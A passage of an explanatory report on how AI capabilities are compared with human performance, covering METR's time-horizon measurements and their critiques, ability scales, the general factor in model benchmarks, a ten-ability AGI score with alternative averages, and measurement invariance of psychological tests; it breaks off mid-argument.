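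The November update also includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But on coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

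### How much depends on the people

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased group of people, many of them its own peers. He concludes that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR reports that most of the contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which partly supports his complaint about the sample.

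How much this matters depends on whether the error is the same for all tasks. If the contractors are twice as fast as typical engineers, every measured task length and horizon is half what it should be. The doubling time does not change, because halving all the horizons leaves the ratios between them the same. But if METR gave the longest tasks to its strongest contractors, those tasks would look shorter than they are for typical engineers, while the short tasks would look about right. METR would then underestimate how fast horizons are growing.

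In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several such errors. If all human times were off by as much as people differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had received the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data.

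Unlike most professionals, the people were also unfamiliar with the project. METR compares them with new hires or freelancers and thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the code. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, they were allowed help from a language model on some of the longer tasks, which were in machine-learning research. Such help would shorten people's times and therefore the horizons, while unfamiliarity would lengthen them. Nobody has measured both effects.

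Another difficulty is that METR ignores failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Suppose four engineers try a task. One finishes in two hours, another finishes in eight, and two give up. METR records a length of four hours, based only on the two who finished. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that many people fail then count as longer.

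If people succeeded at a task half the time, a model that succeeds half the time does as well as they did. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes measuring the task length at which a model's success rate falls below people's. METR has given its human success rates little weight because it thinks the participants had too little incentive to persist with long tasks. The essay argues that these imperfect figures would still be a better guide to human-level performance than a fixed 50% success rate.

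The results depend heavily on the human data. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* applies the proposal to Claude and gets a horizon of about 840,000 years. But if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes. When two success curves fall at nearly the same rate, changing either one can move their crossing point almost anywhere. METR's fixed 50% target is arbitrary, but it avoids this problem.

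### Tasks that a program can score

The tasks also differ from ordinary work in ways that better human times would not fix. Witkin lists differences that METR had described in its original paper. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few involve a scarce resource, and few heavily penalize a single mistake. METR found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, and that their success rates dropped substantially when scoring covered the whole result instead of only what a program can check.

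Such tasks may overstate models' abilities for another reason. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that led to successful attempts and works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR can therefore most easily test models on the same kind of task that developers can most easily train them on. People's work experience is not concentrated on such tasks in the same way.

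OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to these four percentages, with one slope for both months, gives a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours in October, about a tenth of the best horizon on METR's new tasks.

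Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. The gap is too large for a 27-hour horizon to mean 27 hours of ordinary research work. But messiness may explain only part of the gap, because OpenAI estimated the human hours and the two measurements cover different kinds of work and different systems.

The evidence on growth is less clear. On the same rough calculation, OpenAI's 50% horizon was about four times as long in October as in March, doubling every three and a half months, which is close to METR's rate. At 80% success, Naam finds much slower growth between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Four percentages are too few to settle this, but they suggest that messy work could greatly shorten horizons without slowing their growth much.

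### Rating tasks on 18 scales

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can be hard for different reasons. One hour-long task may require specialist knowledge of tax law, while another requires a long chain of reasoning. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, therefore rate every item on 18 scales.

Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and metacognition (knowledge about one's own thinking), and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover things that can make an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality matters because a model may have memorised a common question. Volume matters because ten simple sums are harder to get entirely right than one, even though they need no more mathematical ability. A separate measure records how hard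 the answer is to guess.

Each scale has a written rubric that describes the levels from 0 (the item makes no such demand) to 5 or above, with three sample items for each level. For example, a puzzle that describes how five groups overlap and asks how the first relates to the last may be at level 4 for logical reasoning but level 0 for understanding other minds. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues compared the model's ratings with people's to check that it followed the rubrics.

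They then ran 15 language models on the items and plotted each model's success against the level of demand on each scale. Each model gets 18 curves, one per scale, and the point at which a curve falls gives an estimate of the model's ability on that scale. Suppose there were only four scales, and a model had abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2. The model would probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item demands level 4 on the second scale, where the model has only level 2, and its strength on the third scale would not help.

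The ratings showed that many benchmarks don't isolate the ability their makers say they measure. Some have no items at certain levels of that ability. If every item is at level 2, the test can't separate a model at level 3 from one at level 5. Others require abilities the test wasn't meant to cover. A model might then fail a reasoning test because it doesn't know enough chemistry, or pass because it has seen similar questions before. Either problem weakens claims about a model's ability, even if many people took the test.

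Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model, called an assessor, that uses a new item's demand levels to estimate the chance that the model will answer it correctly. These assessors predicted success better than assessors that used the item's text, including fine-tuned language models, with the largest advantage on tasks and benchmarks that were not in the training data. An average score gives the same forecast for every item. DeepSeek-R1's average of 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, implies the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest.

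This is good evidence that the scales capture much of what makes items hard for language models. It is much weaker evidence about what makes them hard for people, because the predictions use no human test results. The scales come from psychologists' accounts of human abilities, but the claim that a level 3 item is hard for people rests only on the judgement of whoever wrote or applied the rubric.

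### From a level to a share of the world's population

Romero and colleagues try to supply the missing human measurements. They want each level to correspond to the share of the world's population that could answer an item correctly. Nobody has given the items to a representative global sample, so they start from tests with published human results. These include the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a reasoning test taken by participants in the UK Biobank health study, and ICAR, a public collection of reasoning questions.

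A language model then adjusts the results for a target population. The prompt contains the question and its answer, a description of the people who took the test, the share of them who answered correctly, and a description of the target population. The model replies with an estimate of the target population's success rate, which should allow for age, schooling, language and what people forget after leaving school.

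Romero and colleagues checked the method where the right answer was known. They gave five language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked for the success rate of everyone who had taken the test. On ICAR, the average error was between 0.03 and 0.04, so if 60% of people had answered an item correctly, a typical estimate would be three or four percentage points off. On TIMSS, which compares pupils from many countries, the average error was between 0.12 and 0.16, so the estimate for a similar item might be 45% or 75%.

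A fair test also needs to show that the language models' estimates are better than making no adjustment. On ICAR, their estimates had a smaller error than the subgroup's own success rates, which were off by 0.068 on average. On TIMSS, the more varied test, the adjustment made the ranking of items worse. The models' estimates correlated with the true rates at only 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. Both checks were also easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the group whose results the models had to predict. The world's population differs far more from the people in these studies, and Romero and colleagues found larger errors where the cultural distance was greater.

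The estimated success rates allow them to ask how much harder each level is than the one below. They assume that the share of people who succeed, *p*, falls by the same factor *B* at each level:

L = −log_B(p), and therefore p = B^−L

Zhou and colleagues used a base of 10 as a rule of thumb, which means one person in ten would succeed at level 1 and one in a thousand at level 3. Romero and colleagues instead estimate a base for each scale from the items for which that scale's demand is highest. They get about 5.1 for knowledge and 32 for volume, so about one person in 133 (5.1³) would succeed at level 3 for knowledge and one in 32,768 (32³) at level 3 for volume.

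| Scale | Estimated base | People who would succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 1 in 130 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | about 1 in 300 |
| Attention | 17 | about 1 in 4,900 |
| Volume | 32 | about 1 in 33,000 |

If these bases are right, a model at level 3 on both knowledge and volume would meet a fairly uncommon human standard on one and an extremely rare one on the other, so a chart that shows the two levels as equal would be misleading.

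The larger numbers need caution, however, because they come from extending a fitted line far beyond the range of the human tests. If one person in 33,000 can solve an item, a study of 1,000 people will probably not include any of them, and on a multiple-choice test, guessing alone would produce far more correct answers than that. Some scales also give implausible results. Comprehension has a base close to 1, which would mean that nearly everyone succeeds at every level. For understanding other minds, the fitted line makes items with higher ratings appear easier for people. Romero and colleagues think this is probably because they had too few difficult items of that kind. The calibration is useful evidence that equal levels are not equally hard, but it is not yet a reliable way to place a model within the world's population.

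### Adding people to a scale built for models

Another approach starts with a scale built from models' results and adds people to it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can rank models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. But the number has no obvious meaning outside the scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used the index's method and entered groups of people as additional models.

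| Group | Position on the scale | Results behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | crowd-workers and similar groups on three general or school-level tests |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | four tests, one of them taken by a single doctoral student |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | two expert scores on one science test, and an estimate for MMLU |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | teams on a mathematics test, and the rate at which finance experts agreed with one another |
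| Top performer | 4.53 | the top player on one test and an Olympiad medallist on another |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the domain experts at 2.54, and GPT-5, then the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81. The differences between neighbouring groups are less precise than they look because each group has only a few results, and the studies behind them used different time limits, tools and incentives. The MMLU figure for experts is the test makers' estimate, and the figure for finance experts is an agreement rate rather than a test score. A change in one or two of these numbers could easily alter whether a model ranks above or below the nearest group of people.

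The table leaves out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and abstract puzzles that people find easy. When they are included, average people rank above the domain experts, which is a more fundamental problem. This happens because a benchmark counts as hard on this scale if models do badly on it. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests on which models used to do badly, while experts had mostly taken science tests.

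When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab filled in plausible scores for tests that the groups had not taken, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, although average people still ranked too high. Missing data therefore explains much of the strange result. It does not explain why people do better on the puzzles than on the science questions while many models have done the reverse. Leaving out those eight tests makes the scale more orderly by removing the clearest exceptions to the assumption that tasks have the same order of difficulty for people and models.

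### Whether people and models find the same tasks hard

People and models could share an order of difficulty in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, tasks that are harder for people tend to be harder for models too. Romero and colleagues defend this version with earlier experiments on addition and anagrams, in which models failed more often as the problems became harder by measures that also predicted human errors. In the stronger sense, a task's difficulty for people would be almost enough to predict whether a model solves it. GPT-5's results count against the stronger version, because among tasks that take people about two hours, it always solved some and never solved others.

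Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the time people need for METR's software tasks predicts how hard the tasks are for models. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve shared by all 26 models. Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole range, which supports the weaker assumption that software tasks tend to be harder for models when they take people longer. But the curve was almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so within that range, a task that takes people ten times as long was hardly any harder for models.

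Small improvements can therefore produce large jumps in the horizon. If a model succeeds on 48% of tasks throughout the flat range, its 50% horizon is below two minutes, while a slightly better model that succeeds on 52% has a horizon above 30 minutes. The real curve is not perfectly flat, but moving from three minutes to 30 was still much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases, so they look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curve was more accurate than METR's at predicting results for tasks they had held back, especially for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

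They also estimated each model's ability directly from its successes, without converting the result into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons on the logarithmic chart. This supports the trend, because models did improve steadily on these tasks. But it is weaker evidence for the units, so the chart may be a good record of ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

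Outside software, even the weaker assumption can fail. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to apply the method to questions about videos, where human time had little correlation with models' success. Another study they cite found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A horizon measured on code therefore may not apply to other work that takes people equally long. Anyone using the method in a new field first has to check whether longer tasks there are harder for models.

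That check is less informative when a language model also estimates how hard the tasks are for people. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a language model to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need for each task, and a single curve fitted the results well. The estimates may be accurate, but they may also partly reflect which tasks are hard for language models, which would improve the fit without revealing anything about people. Timing even a few dozen researchers on the same tasks would help distinguish the two explanations.

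## Whether models have a general ability like the one found in people

Someone who does very well on a vocabulary test will probably also be better than average at arithmetic and spatial puzzles. People's scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The psychologist Charles Spearman described it in 1904, and later researchers found it across many cultures and kinds of test. Because of this pattern, an employer can use an exam result to infer something about abilities the exam did not cover. Readers can make the same inference from a model's top score only if models' abilities correlate as people's do.

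### The general factor in people

Correlations run from −1 to 1, and zero means that one score doesn't help predict another. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve. People who score two standard deviations above average on the first test (about the 98th percentile) will average one standard deviation above the mean on the second (about the 84th percentile). About one in eight of them will be below average on the second test, but only about one in 4,000 will be two or more standard deviations below average. A high score on one test therefore doesn't predict a person's other scores precisely, but it makes an extreme weakness elsewhere very unlikely.

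Factor analysis can summarize such correlations with a single dimension, the general factor (*g*), which accounts for much of the correlation among the tests. In people, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) lists reasons to take it seriously. General factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts job performance, educational attainment and health.

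Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* causes the correlations between test scores or only summarizes them. Spearman thought *g* reflected a kind of "mental energy", and Arthur Jensen later linked it to the speed or efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without a single underlying capacity. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 skills, half of what each requires, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, and a general factor appears in the data even though nobody has a general ability. Another theory, mutualism, holds that developing one ability helps develop others, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

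The dispute matters most for predictions about new tasks. If *g* is a real capacity, a high score is a reason to expect better performance on any task that uses it. If Thomson was right, it is a reason to expect better performance only on tasks that need some of the same small skills.

### The same analysis with models as test-takers

To look for a general factor in models, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. They make a table with a row for every model and a column for every benchmark, and rescale the columns so that all have the same average and spread. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns and look for the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differ most. This sum is the first principal component. If *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, its share of the total variance is

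share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If five benchmarks are uncorrelated, the first component explains 20% of the variance in scores, because each benchmark contributes a fifth of the total. The share rises to 60% if every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.5, and to 90% if every pair correlates at 0.875. Small tables of scores can produce a large first component by chance, so researchers also use parallel analysis, which compares the results with those from many tables of random numbers of the same size. They keep a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in 95% of the random tables.

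Any table of scores has a first principal component, so finding one is little evidence of a general ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) therefore prefers factor models, which assume that a few unobserved traits produce the correlations between scores. A factor model predicts what those correlations should be, so it can be tested against the data.

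Ilić and Gignac used a factor model. In March 2024 they collected results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered subjects such as law, health, history and mathematics. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. By the formula above, a first principal component would account for at least 75% of the variance in the same data, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

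The general factor was stronger in models than it usually is in people, partly because the tests were longer and their scores contained less of the random error that weakens correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also fairly alike, with none for spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. But this similarity probably doesn't account for the whole difference, since even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

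### Achievement or intelligence

A general factor in models could reflect how much they have learned rather than how well they handle new tasks. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining Intelligence*, call success that comes from learning achievement or expertise, and reserve "intelligence" for success on novel tasks. They expect current ways of training and testing AI to produce achievement.

Krakauer attributes the same conclusion to the study of 591 models, but Ilić and Gignac were more cautious. They wrote that it remains unclear whether their factor represents intelligence or achievement, and called it "artificial general ability" to avoid choosing. Their correlations could not distinguish the two. If some pupils in an equally quick group had ten years of school and others only four, their marks in history, chemistry and French would correlate strongly and produce a general factor that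 measured only schooling.

Ilić and Gignac also tested whether models' abilities divide into the same groups as people's. They sorted their tests into four groups from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. A factor model with these four groups gave no interpretable solution. The data instead fitted a general factor plus one smaller factor that combined reading with specialist knowledge. This is only weak evidence that models' abilities divide differently, because reading and specialist knowledge are also hard to separate in people, and the reasoning tests were not very good.

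### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer asked how the pattern had changed over time. He compiled scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing, and only 19 models had results on all five of his main benchmarks. Among those 19 models, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then divided the models by release date, using four benchmarks: MMLU, two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and a programming test (HumanEval).

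| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer thinks models used to improve at everything together because developers all relied on larger networks and more data. They then began to specialise, and the general factor weakened.

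Four models are far too few to support the last figure, 64%. Krakauer himself says that parallel analysis is impossible with four models and four benchmarks. By a rough calculation, the first component would typically account for about 60% of the variance even if the four models' scores were random, because so few points nearly always line up in some direction. The shares for the two middle periods are clearly above chance, but they come from eight and seven models. None of his parallel analyses confirmed a second factor.

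Saturated benchmarks may also have contributed to the fall. When nearly all new models score around 95% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise and cannot correlate strongly with anything. Krakauer discusses this problem for comparisons over time, but his figures for the separate periods do not correct for it.

Krakauer also reports that most of the remaining correlations are negative once the general component is removed, and concludes that improving one ability weakens another. Much of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a component, removing it forces each model's five remaining scores to add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above zero on one must be below zero on others. The average correlation among the remaining scores must then be about −0.25, whatever the models are like, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairs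 that stay positive, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, may still be informative.

Larger studies give little sign that the general factor has broken down. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the 96 entries on a July 2026 leaderboard that had scores for all 12 benchmarks. Each entry is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once. The first principal component explained 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis again supported only one factor. Other rules for counting factors give higher numbers. Zhu cites one study that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60.

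### Why models' scores rise together

Psychologists usually study people of similar ages at about the same time, whereas a table of models may span several years of rapid progress. Later models do better on everything, which is enough to make scores on different benchmarks correlate. Krakauer found that release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on his five main benchmarks. If date accounted for 60% of the variance in each of two benchmarks, they would correlate at 0.6 even if they had nothing else in common.

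Both Krakauer and Zhu removed this trend by analysing how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. The share of variance explained by Krakauer's first component fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu measured the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, which fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the true change could be anything from a rise of five points to a fall of 33. In both studies one general factor remained after the adjustment, so release date does not fully explain it.

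One cause of progress over time could be a real general ability that developers have learned to increase. An obvious way to increase it would be to make networks larger. In the study of 591 models, size correlated with the general factor at 0.54. According to Zhu, Kearns found that the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once he controlled for size. An experiment by Google provides better evidence than these correlations. Google trained its PaLM 2 model at four sizes, and performance on 27 tests increased with size, though not evenly. Increasing size can therefore raise many scores at once, but this doesn't show whether larger models have more general ability or have simply learned more of everything.

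If release date is the main reason for the correlation, a high score mostly shows that a model is recent. That is useful for deciding whether to replace a three-year-old system, but much less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month.

Overlapping training data would have a different implication. Most developers train on much the same public documents, and a developer that collects more of them or filters them better will improve its model's scores in law, medicine and history together. A good score in law would then be a sign of good scores in other well-documented subjects, but a poor guide to performance on tasks that few people have written about, such as a particular company's procedures.

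Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and work to raise their models' scores on them. A company that prepares its model for a dozen well-known tests will raise all twelve scores, so a high score on one may predict high scores on the others but little about performance on other tasks. None of these studies measures how much of the general factor comes from shared data or from deliberate preparation. Testing the same models on tasks written after their training would help, especially tasks unlike those on the leaderboards.

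The correlations may also be due more to the tests than to the models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes from its single factor that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and therefore argues for new tests of more basic abilities. Ten benchmarks that all require a model to read a hard question and reason in text would produce a general factor even if the models had few other abilities.

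### From one benchmark to another, and from models to people

The general factor predicts results on other benchmarks well, whatever its cause. Zhu left out each of four benchmarks of professional and office work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variance, compared with 46% for release timing and size alone. Three separate factors did slightly better, at 81%, but this advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. The test was fairly easy because the predictors still included the other three benchmarks of professional work.

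One benchmark score predicts another better in models than one test score predicts another in people. The average correlation between two tests among the 591 models is 0.73. Two tests with that correlation share about 53% of their variance, compared with 20 to 25% for two typical human tests.

But these correlations compare models only with one another, so they don't show how any model compares with people. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a knowledge test and 5, 10 and 15 on a memory test, while people average 60 on both. The models' scores correlate perfectly, yet the best model is far above people in knowledge and far below them in memory. Adding 50 points to every model's memory score would bring all three within 5 points of the human average without changing the correlation. A strong general factor among models therefore gives no reason to think that a model at the human level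 on one test will be at the human level on another, so each ability has to be checked separately.

### Ten human abilities in one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of factor analyses of human tests. Each ability is worth ten points, so a system needs all ten to score 100. Each also consists of narrower abilities with their own tasks. Reasoning, for example, includes deduction, planning and understanding what other people believe.

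| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

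Both models scored zero for storing memories because neither could keep what it learned from recent experience, such as a user's preferences or the plot of a story, and recall it later. GPT-5 scored four points for retrieval because it could produce ideas and words fluently but often made up facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skills and specialised job knowledge from the score, and they don't offer it as a forecast of automation. Testers can assess the tasks by hand with the best tests available, because the score isn't tied to a fixed dataset. This makes the definition harder to train for but leaves more to the testers' judgement.

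The list comes from human data, but using it as a checklist of what an educated adult can do does not assume that models' abilities are organised like people's. It is harder to justify the assumption that a few tasks can represent a whole ability in a model as they do in people. That requires measurement invariance, meaning that the tasks measure the same ability in the same way in both. The equal weights were chosen to reward breadth and are not required by human test data.

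### How an average can hide a zero

Because the total is an average of ten abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no lasting memory should not count as more than halfway to general intelligence just because it is good at mathematics. He argues that people's abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one limits the rest.

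He compares several kinds of average, all special cases of one formula for scores s₁ to sₙ:

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the scores multiplied together), and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower *p* is, the more the weakest score counts. Here are three imaginary systems with the same arithmetic mean:

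| System | Knowledge | Reasoning | Memory | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60 | 42 | 24 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (He used an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58%.)

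The objection to the arithmetic mean is sound, but the stricter averages handle zeros badly. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero however good the system is at everything else, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. The same method gives 15% with the scores in the table above, but replacing the zero with 1% gives 39%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to choose between a score of a millionth and a hundredth of full marks. Fourati's combined measure reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

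The stricter averages also let one ability dominate. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from zero to three points out of ten, its total would rise from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would jump from 15% to 54%. Whether such a jump is reasonable depends on how the model is used. Lasting memory matters a great deal for a year-long project but hardly at all for translating a letter. Reporting all ten scores avoids choosing an average and takes up only one line.

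As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, so the table does not show how current models would score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of those colleagues, estimates a 50% chance that a model will score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He reaffirmed this forecast after newer models came out. A system could score 95 with nine complete abilities and only half of the tenth.

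### "Human-level" with an uneven profile

People's abilities are uneven too, but extreme gaps are rare. By the earlier calculation, only about one in 4,000 people at the 98th percentile on one test would be equally far below average on another. A listener who hears "human-level" therefore pictures someone without such gaps. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and writing and none for storing memories, a combination that in people suggests severe amnesia. It was at the level of an educated adult in two of the ten abilities and below it in the other eight, so on this test "human-level" was a fair description of its mathematics but not of the model as a whole.

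Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, tasks or conditions. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he tested the claim that current systems are generally intelligent because they outperform an educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance, and failed under those that require a full profile of human abilities or efficient learning of new skills. These differences in definition help explain why four scholars at UC San Diego conclude that current models already have general intelligence, as Johnson reports, while Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 little more than halfway to it.

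Newer models also have very uneven scores, but these can be hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on ARC-AGI-3, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. On more practical tests, it scored 72.6% for operating a computer, 59.3% for office tasks and 41.4% for automating workflows, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The workflow score comes without a human baseline, so it may not show a weakness relative to people, who might score lower. In METR's November 2026 results, models were strong at coding but worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results are better evidence of an uneven profile because people did the same tasks.

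## Whether a human test measures the same thing in a model

People and language models can do the same tasks under the same rules and still get scores that mean different things. When psychologists give a test to a new group, they check for measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in the same way across groups. Much of the dispute about giving human tests to AI systems is about whether the tests would pass that check with language models.

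### From answers to traits

When developers try out a test's items on a sample of people, they estimate how the answers to each item depend on the trait, a step called calibration. Sühr and colleagues use the simplest version, a straight line:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is the answer to one item, for example on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). ξ (xi) is the test-taker's level of the trait, such as extraversion. Each item has its own intercept α and loading λ. The intercept is the expected answer at a trait level of zero. The loading is how much the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, so an item with a loading near zero is almost useless for measuring the trait. The last term, ε, covers everything else that affects the answer, such as mood or a misread word.

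Test developers can't observe the trait, so they estimate the loadings from the correlations between items. If the trait is all that the items have in common, and the trait and the answers are rescaled to a standard deviation of one, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. Items with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 would correlate at 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, and developers work backwards from such correlations to the loadings. This only works if test-takers answer differently, because an item that everybody answers the same way doesn't correlate with anything.

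The psychologist William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993. A test has this property if, for every trait level *y* and every group *g*,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that an answer is at or below a chosen value, and the vertical bar means "given that". The left side describes the answers of test-takers in group *g* with trait level *y*, and the right side describes the answers of all test-takers with that trait level. If the two sides are equal, a test-taker's group does not help predict her answers once her trait level is known. The groups can still have different average scores, as long as the difference comes from the trait.

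### What goes wrong when the equation differs

Suppose extraversion runs from 0 to 5, and an item has α = 1 and λ = 0.8 for people. For models, α = 3.4 and λ = 0.2, perhaps because their training makes them agree with most friendly statements. A model with a trait level of 1 then has an expected score of 3.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.6. A researcher who has only the human equation will solve 3.6 = 1 + 0.8ξ and conclude that the model's trait level is 3.25.

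| True trait level | Person's expected score | Model's expected score | Model's level according to the human equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.25 |

The model at level 1 appears more extraverted than a person at level 3, although it is actually much less extraverted. The human equation also makes models look more alike than they are. The least and most extraverted models are five points apart, but the researcher sees a difference of only 1.25.

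A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only the loadings λ to match. If models had the human loading of 0.8 but an intercept of 2.6, models at levels 1 and 2 would score 3.4 and 4.2. Estimating their levels with the human equation would give 3 and 4. The difference between the estimates would be correct, but both would be two points too high. Metric invariance is therefore enough to measure how far apart two models are, but determining whether a model is above the human average also requires the intercepts α to match.

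### The argument against human tests

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a personality test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

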